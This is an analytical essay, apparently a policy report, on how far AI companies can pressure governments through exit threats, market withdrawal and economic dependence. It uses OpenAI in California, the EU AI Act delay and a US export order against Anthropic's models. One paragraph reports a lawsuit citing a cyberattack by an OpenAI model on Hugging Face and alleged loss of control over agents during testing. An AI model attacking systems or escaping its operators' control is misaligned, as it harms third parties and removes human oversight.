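In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed a corporate restructuring on which $19 billion of funding depended, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm, which it wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could challenge the plan because he supervises charitable assets. OpenAI replied to the report that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", as quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). That statement did not rule out that executives had discussed a move, but OpenAI never publicly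 threatened to leave.

Seven weeks later the two sides settled. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and the nonprofit kept control of it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions on charitable assets and safety "as well as a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The memorandum itself requires OpenAI to give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move its headquarters out of the state, which gives officials time to object but would not on its own stop a move.

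Bonta evidently thought that keeping OpenAI in California was worth announcing alongside its safety commitments. Officials don't usually treat a firm's decision to stay as a concession unless they feel structural pressure. But OpenAI needed his consent soon, and a great deal of money depended on it. Moving would have disrupted its staff and might not have ended his authority over assets that a California charity had built up. OpenAI got its restructuring, with conditions. Nobody outside the talks can say whether those conditions would have been stricter if the newspaper had never reported the discussions.

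In November 2026, after the settlement, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026), the complaint relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law and cites a cyberattack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Moving its head office out of California would do little to protect OpenAI from such a suit, which concerns past conduct and harm to Californians.

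Lansing contrasts OpenAI with Waymo, the driverless car company. When California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways that same month after a series of traffic violations, the company obeyed and also withdrew them from highways in its other markets. Waymo was preparing to expand to London and Japan and needed a reputation for safety there. Good relations with one regulator can protect profit elsewhere, and the simple formula leaves out this reason to comply.

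OpenAI also changed its position on state regulation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, warning that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. In 2026 it began supporting stronger state laws. One likely reason is that leaving had become less useful. Several states have adopted bills similar to the AI law California eventually passed, so a company that moved between these states would avoid few of the rules and could no longer stop them from spreading. It would do better to influence their content. Such support can still be strategic. Lansing notes that the California law OpenAI endorsed was far weaker than its original draft.

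### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The largest concession AI companies have obtained in Europe is a delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Exit threats explain little of the postponement. Altman had withdrawn his remark three years earlier, and Apple's dispute is about a different law. The Commission also proposed the postponement in November 2025, seven months before Apple announced it would withhold Siri AI.

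The best-documented cause is that the technical standards were not ready. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following these detailed standards, and without them even a willing company would have had trouble knowing what to build. The European bodies drafting them had fallen well behind schedule. The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, but set fixed dates by which the duties would begin at the latest.

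But the EU could have kept the date despite the late standards and enforced the rules leniently at first. In July 2025 the Commission was still ruling out a pause. That month the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year delay. The Trump administration was attacking European digital rules and threatening tariffs over them, although it complained mostly about other laws. European officials had also spent the previous year worrying that regulation was discouraging investment and leaving the continent behind in AI.

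The late standards gave officials a respectable reason to accept a delay, and lobbying and American pressure probably made them more willing to accept it. We can't tell from the public sequence of events how much each contributed. The worry about investment comes closest to structural power in Lindblom's sense.

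## Whether replacing workers with AI strengthens the companies' leverage

Any large industry gains influence when officials worry about losing investment. Some writers give reasons to expect AI companies to gain more, because their product can do the work of the people a government now relies on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI capital (the chips, data centres and models that do work people would otherwise do) takes over these roles, states will need its owners instead. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare the result to countries that depend on oil revenue and can neglect their populations.

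Both works are mainly about citizens losing influence. It is a further inference that companies' threats to leave could then become more effective. That inference can be based on tax revenue, current production, the decline of strikes or joint action by a few firms, and all four versions assume that AI replaces workers on a large scale. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

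### Tax revenue

Governments in rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. According to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), personal income taxes supply about a quarter of revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and social security contributions supply a similar share. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in 2022. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that workers receive around 60 percent of income in the United States, a share that has held for over a century. If that share falls, the tax base shifts from millions of workers, few of whom would emigrate over a policy, to a much smaller number of companies.

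Suppose national income is 100, the government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and the firms that might leave earn half of all capital income.

| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 10.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 19.5 |
| Tax from firms that might leave | 3 | 5.25 |
| Their part of total revenue | 12.5% | 27% |

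The share of government revenue at risk more than doubles, because the mobile firms pay more tax while wage earners pay less. Half of capital income is a high guess for these firms' share, since landlords and shops cannot easily leave. If the mobile firms earn only a tenth of it, the share of revenue at risk rises from 2.5 to 5.4 percent, the same proportional increase. The government could restore its revenue to 24 by raising the tax on capital income to about 21 percent, but this would make it more dependent on the mobile firms, which would then pay 7.5, or 31 percent of the total.

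Growth would make the companies' exit less damaging. If AI also doubles national income to 200, the government would collect 39, and it would still collect 28.5 after the companies left, more than it did before AI replaced any workers. Officials' willingness to let the companies leave would then depend on how much of the new revenue they had already committed.

The example also leaves out consumption taxes, which offer the best way around the problem. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as capital's share of output approaches 100 percent, the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero. If wages make up 5 percent of output, a wage tax can raise at most 5 percent of output. They recommend consumption taxes instead. A steady 25 percent consumption tax takes the same purchasing power as a 20 percent wage tax plus a one-time 20 percent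 levy on existing wealth. Like Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on uninvested profits, the consumption tax leaves the return on new investment unchanged.

A company can do little to escape such a tax by moving its offices abroad, because its customers go on paying the tax as long as it keeps selling to them. Korinek and Lockwood would treat a "token tax", a charge on the text or images that AI systems generate, in the same way if it applied only to final consumers and not to businesses. ITIF, which opposes special taxes on AI, reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has discussed a token tax and that OpenAI has suggested considering higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. These statements count against the idea that the companies are preparing to leave to avoid taxes, though a company risks little by endorsing a tax before a government has drafted one.

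Korinek and Lockwood's model has a single economy in which households and the government own all the capital, so it leaves out the possibility of capital moving abroad. This omission matters most in the later stage they describe, when AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and people consume little of it. The government then has to tax AI capital directly. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. An owner who could move the capital to a country that taxed it at 1 percent would have good reason to, and the companies would regain the leverage that a consumption tax had taken from them.

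Data centres limit how much capital can move. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign mining or oil companies. A government offers generous terms to attract the investment. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take the mine away, so the government can demand more. A data centre's buildings and power grid connection are similarly fixed in place. But the chips inside go out of date within several years, and the owner may decide not to replace them if the government raised taxes on the first generation.

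AI models are far easier to move than data centres. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading openly published models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company could therefore leave its data centre to another tenant, serve the country from abroad, and try to book the profits abroad too. By Vernon's reasoning, the government would have a hold over the building but only a weak one over the profits.

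### Production that stops at once

When firms withhold investment, their existing factories keep running. Take an economy that produces 100 a year and invests 20. If firms cut investment by a quarter, builders and equipment makers lose orders worth 5. If the cancelled projects would have returned 10 percent, the economy's capacity the following year is 0.5 lower than it would have been. If instead an AI company switches off a service that does a tenth of the country's work, output could fall the same day to a rate of 90 a year, and further if other work depends on the service.

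Barnett expects this kind of dependence to make governments reluctant to restrain AI, because the immediate drawbacks of restraint grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. Barnett thinks the dependence is difficult to reverse, but that the political influence of AI companies, which works mainly through lobbying, is reversible.

Barnett, however, has in mind a limit on training new and more dangerous models. Existing models could keep doing their current work. To halt production in protest, a company would have to switch off a service that the rule allows and give up its income from a tenth of the country's work. Greater reliance on a company raises the country's loss if it leaves, but it also raises the profit the company would give up, which counts against the threat under the credibility test applied to OpenAI and Apple.

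Customers can also replace a supplier that leaves. If they lose the service for one month and then switch to rivals whose models do the work 90 percent as well, they lose about 1.75 in the first year, compared with 10 if they found no replacement. Models with published weights offer further protection because, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A ministry that has downloaded such a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

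Serving a whole country takes far more chips than running one copy of a model, and rivals might not have enough to spare for a large competitor's customers. Published models also trail the best proprietary ones by some months, so users would lose most where only the newest models can do the job. A bank or hospital that has built its software around one supplier would need time to test another. Substitution therefore protects a country best if its firms have prepared for it, for example by keeping a second supplier under contract.

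### Strikes and jobs

Workers can also stop production, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose this power. A union gains little by striking if the employer can have AI do the work. In Block's account, governments accepted reforms that investors disliked mainly because workers pressured them. If strikes stopped working, governments would have less reason to pass reforms that might hurt business confidence. Kulveit and colleagues add that automated surveillance and policing could also weaken protest.

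A company that employs few people has few jobs to take away by leaving. Tesla could offer Brandenburg 12,000 jobs, but a data centre needs only a small staff once it is built. If a company withdrew an AI service that had replaced workers, employers might even hire people back to do the work, at higher cost, so displaced workers could have more reason to welcome the company's departure than to fear it.

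This reply weakens with time. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take and firms stop offering that training. A country that lost its AI services after ten years of this might have few people able to do the work. The threat to leave would therefore be weak just after AI replaced a group of workers and grow stronger as their skills disappeared.

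Citizens also keep their votes when they lose the power to strike. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively strong democracies avoided the damage. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, has built a public investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion. Strong democracies could avoid similar damage from AI. But if voters live on benefits paid out of AI profits, a company that threatens to leave threatens their income almost as directly as a factory owner threatens wages. The strength of that threat again depends on what the government taxes and where.

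### Joint action by a few firms

A supplier that leaves is easy to replace only if its rivals stay. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that control over AI will rest with a few players: the developers, the states where they are based, and the companies that supply chips, robots, electricity and raw materials. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member gets enough of the benefit to justify the effort. So it seems that a few AI companies could threaten to leave together.

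Each company would have a strong incentive to stay if the others left. Suppose three suppliers each earn 40 a year in a country, and a new rule would cost each of them 15. If two leave, the third can take over their customers and earn up to 105 after compliance costs. If the other two stay, it still earns 25 by staying and nothing by leaving. A joint departure could be worthwhile only if the companies feared that other countries would copy the rule, and even then each would prefer to stay while the other two left. In Canada, Google reached an agreement with the government while Meta continued to block news.

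Antitrust law is a further obstacle to companies acting together. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The court treated this as an illegal agreement between competitors, even though the lawyers were trying to change public policy. AI companies that agreed to abandon a market would risk a similar ruling.

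They may lobby together, however, and have done so successfully. In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration planned to give itself 90 days to test the cybersecurity of leading AI models before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that the president dropped this plan after industry leaders argued it would slow American AI development relative to China. The final executive order allowed 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing. No company needed to threaten to leave, because officials already believed the country depended on the industry's progress. Concentration probably helps AI companies more in lobbying than it would in a joint exit.

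### When the home government gives the order

About two weeks after that success, the same administration showed how much power it had over a single developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted by Froman in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

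A company gains no leverage by threatening to withhold a product that the government already wants withheld. Anthropic also could not easily have moved out of the US government's reach. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's most advanced AI computing capacity. A developer that left the country would still need American chips and cloud services, and Washington could restrict those too.

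Still, the government had reasons to settle. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare observed during the dispute that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which is an example of what Block means by business confidence. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. Its legal basis was also uncertain, because it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The two sides negotiated the final agreement privately, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, so outsiders cannot easily judge which of them gave up more.

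Within the same month, the administration gave way to the industry over testing and coerced one company in it. These decisions are compatible because shutting down one developer's models does the country little harm while its competitors keep working, whereas slowing all developers would have risked the lead over China that the administration wanted to protect. The availability of substitutes therefore weakens each company's leverage over its home government without weakening the industry's.

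The shutdown is a poor test of what happens when people lose AI they rely on. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, according to the R Street Institute, so few customers could have built their work around it. A similar order against a model that had run payrolls and hospital records for two years would cause far more disruption, and the government would have to weigh that disruption before issuing the order.

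### States that only buy the service

Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws, partly for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. This fear makes most sense in a country that hosts developers. A country that only buys their services has little AI development to lose, and perhaps little tax. In the earlier example, with a labour share of 30 percent, if the mobile firms book their profits abroad from the start, the government collects 14.25 instead of 19.5. AI has already cost the government this revenue, but the firms cannot threaten to take away tax they never paid.

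A jurisdiction that buys AI from foreign developers risks losing the service itself, so it faces market withdrawal and product withholding more than relocation. Its main source of leverage is its customers' money. It can make compliance a condition of selling to them, as the EU does with Apple, and it can tax what they buy. But it has no authority over the developer's headquarters and often none over the chips, so it cannot order a company to keep a service running, whereas the United States could order the company to stop.

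The buyer is also exposed to decisions the company does not make. Toma reports that the June order disrupted businesses and governments across Europe, none of which had a dispute with Anthropic. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat warns that if economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, the US government will control the on-off switch. Washington would then hold much of the leverage that comes from stopping production, and a developer could not credibly promise its foreign customers that it would stay.

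In response to US curbs on AI access, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" in a letter released on 28 June. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, but did not say how the move would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

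Such offers could strengthen companies against their home governments even if nobody moves, because they make a threat to relocate more believable. This one probably did little, because Europe could not supply what Anthropic would have had to leave behind. Toma argues that moving a company does not move its dependencies, and notes that American firms supply about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. To become a real alternative, the EU would first have to attract many more chips and data centres. By Vernon's reasoning, it would have to offer its most generous terms before anyone had built anything.
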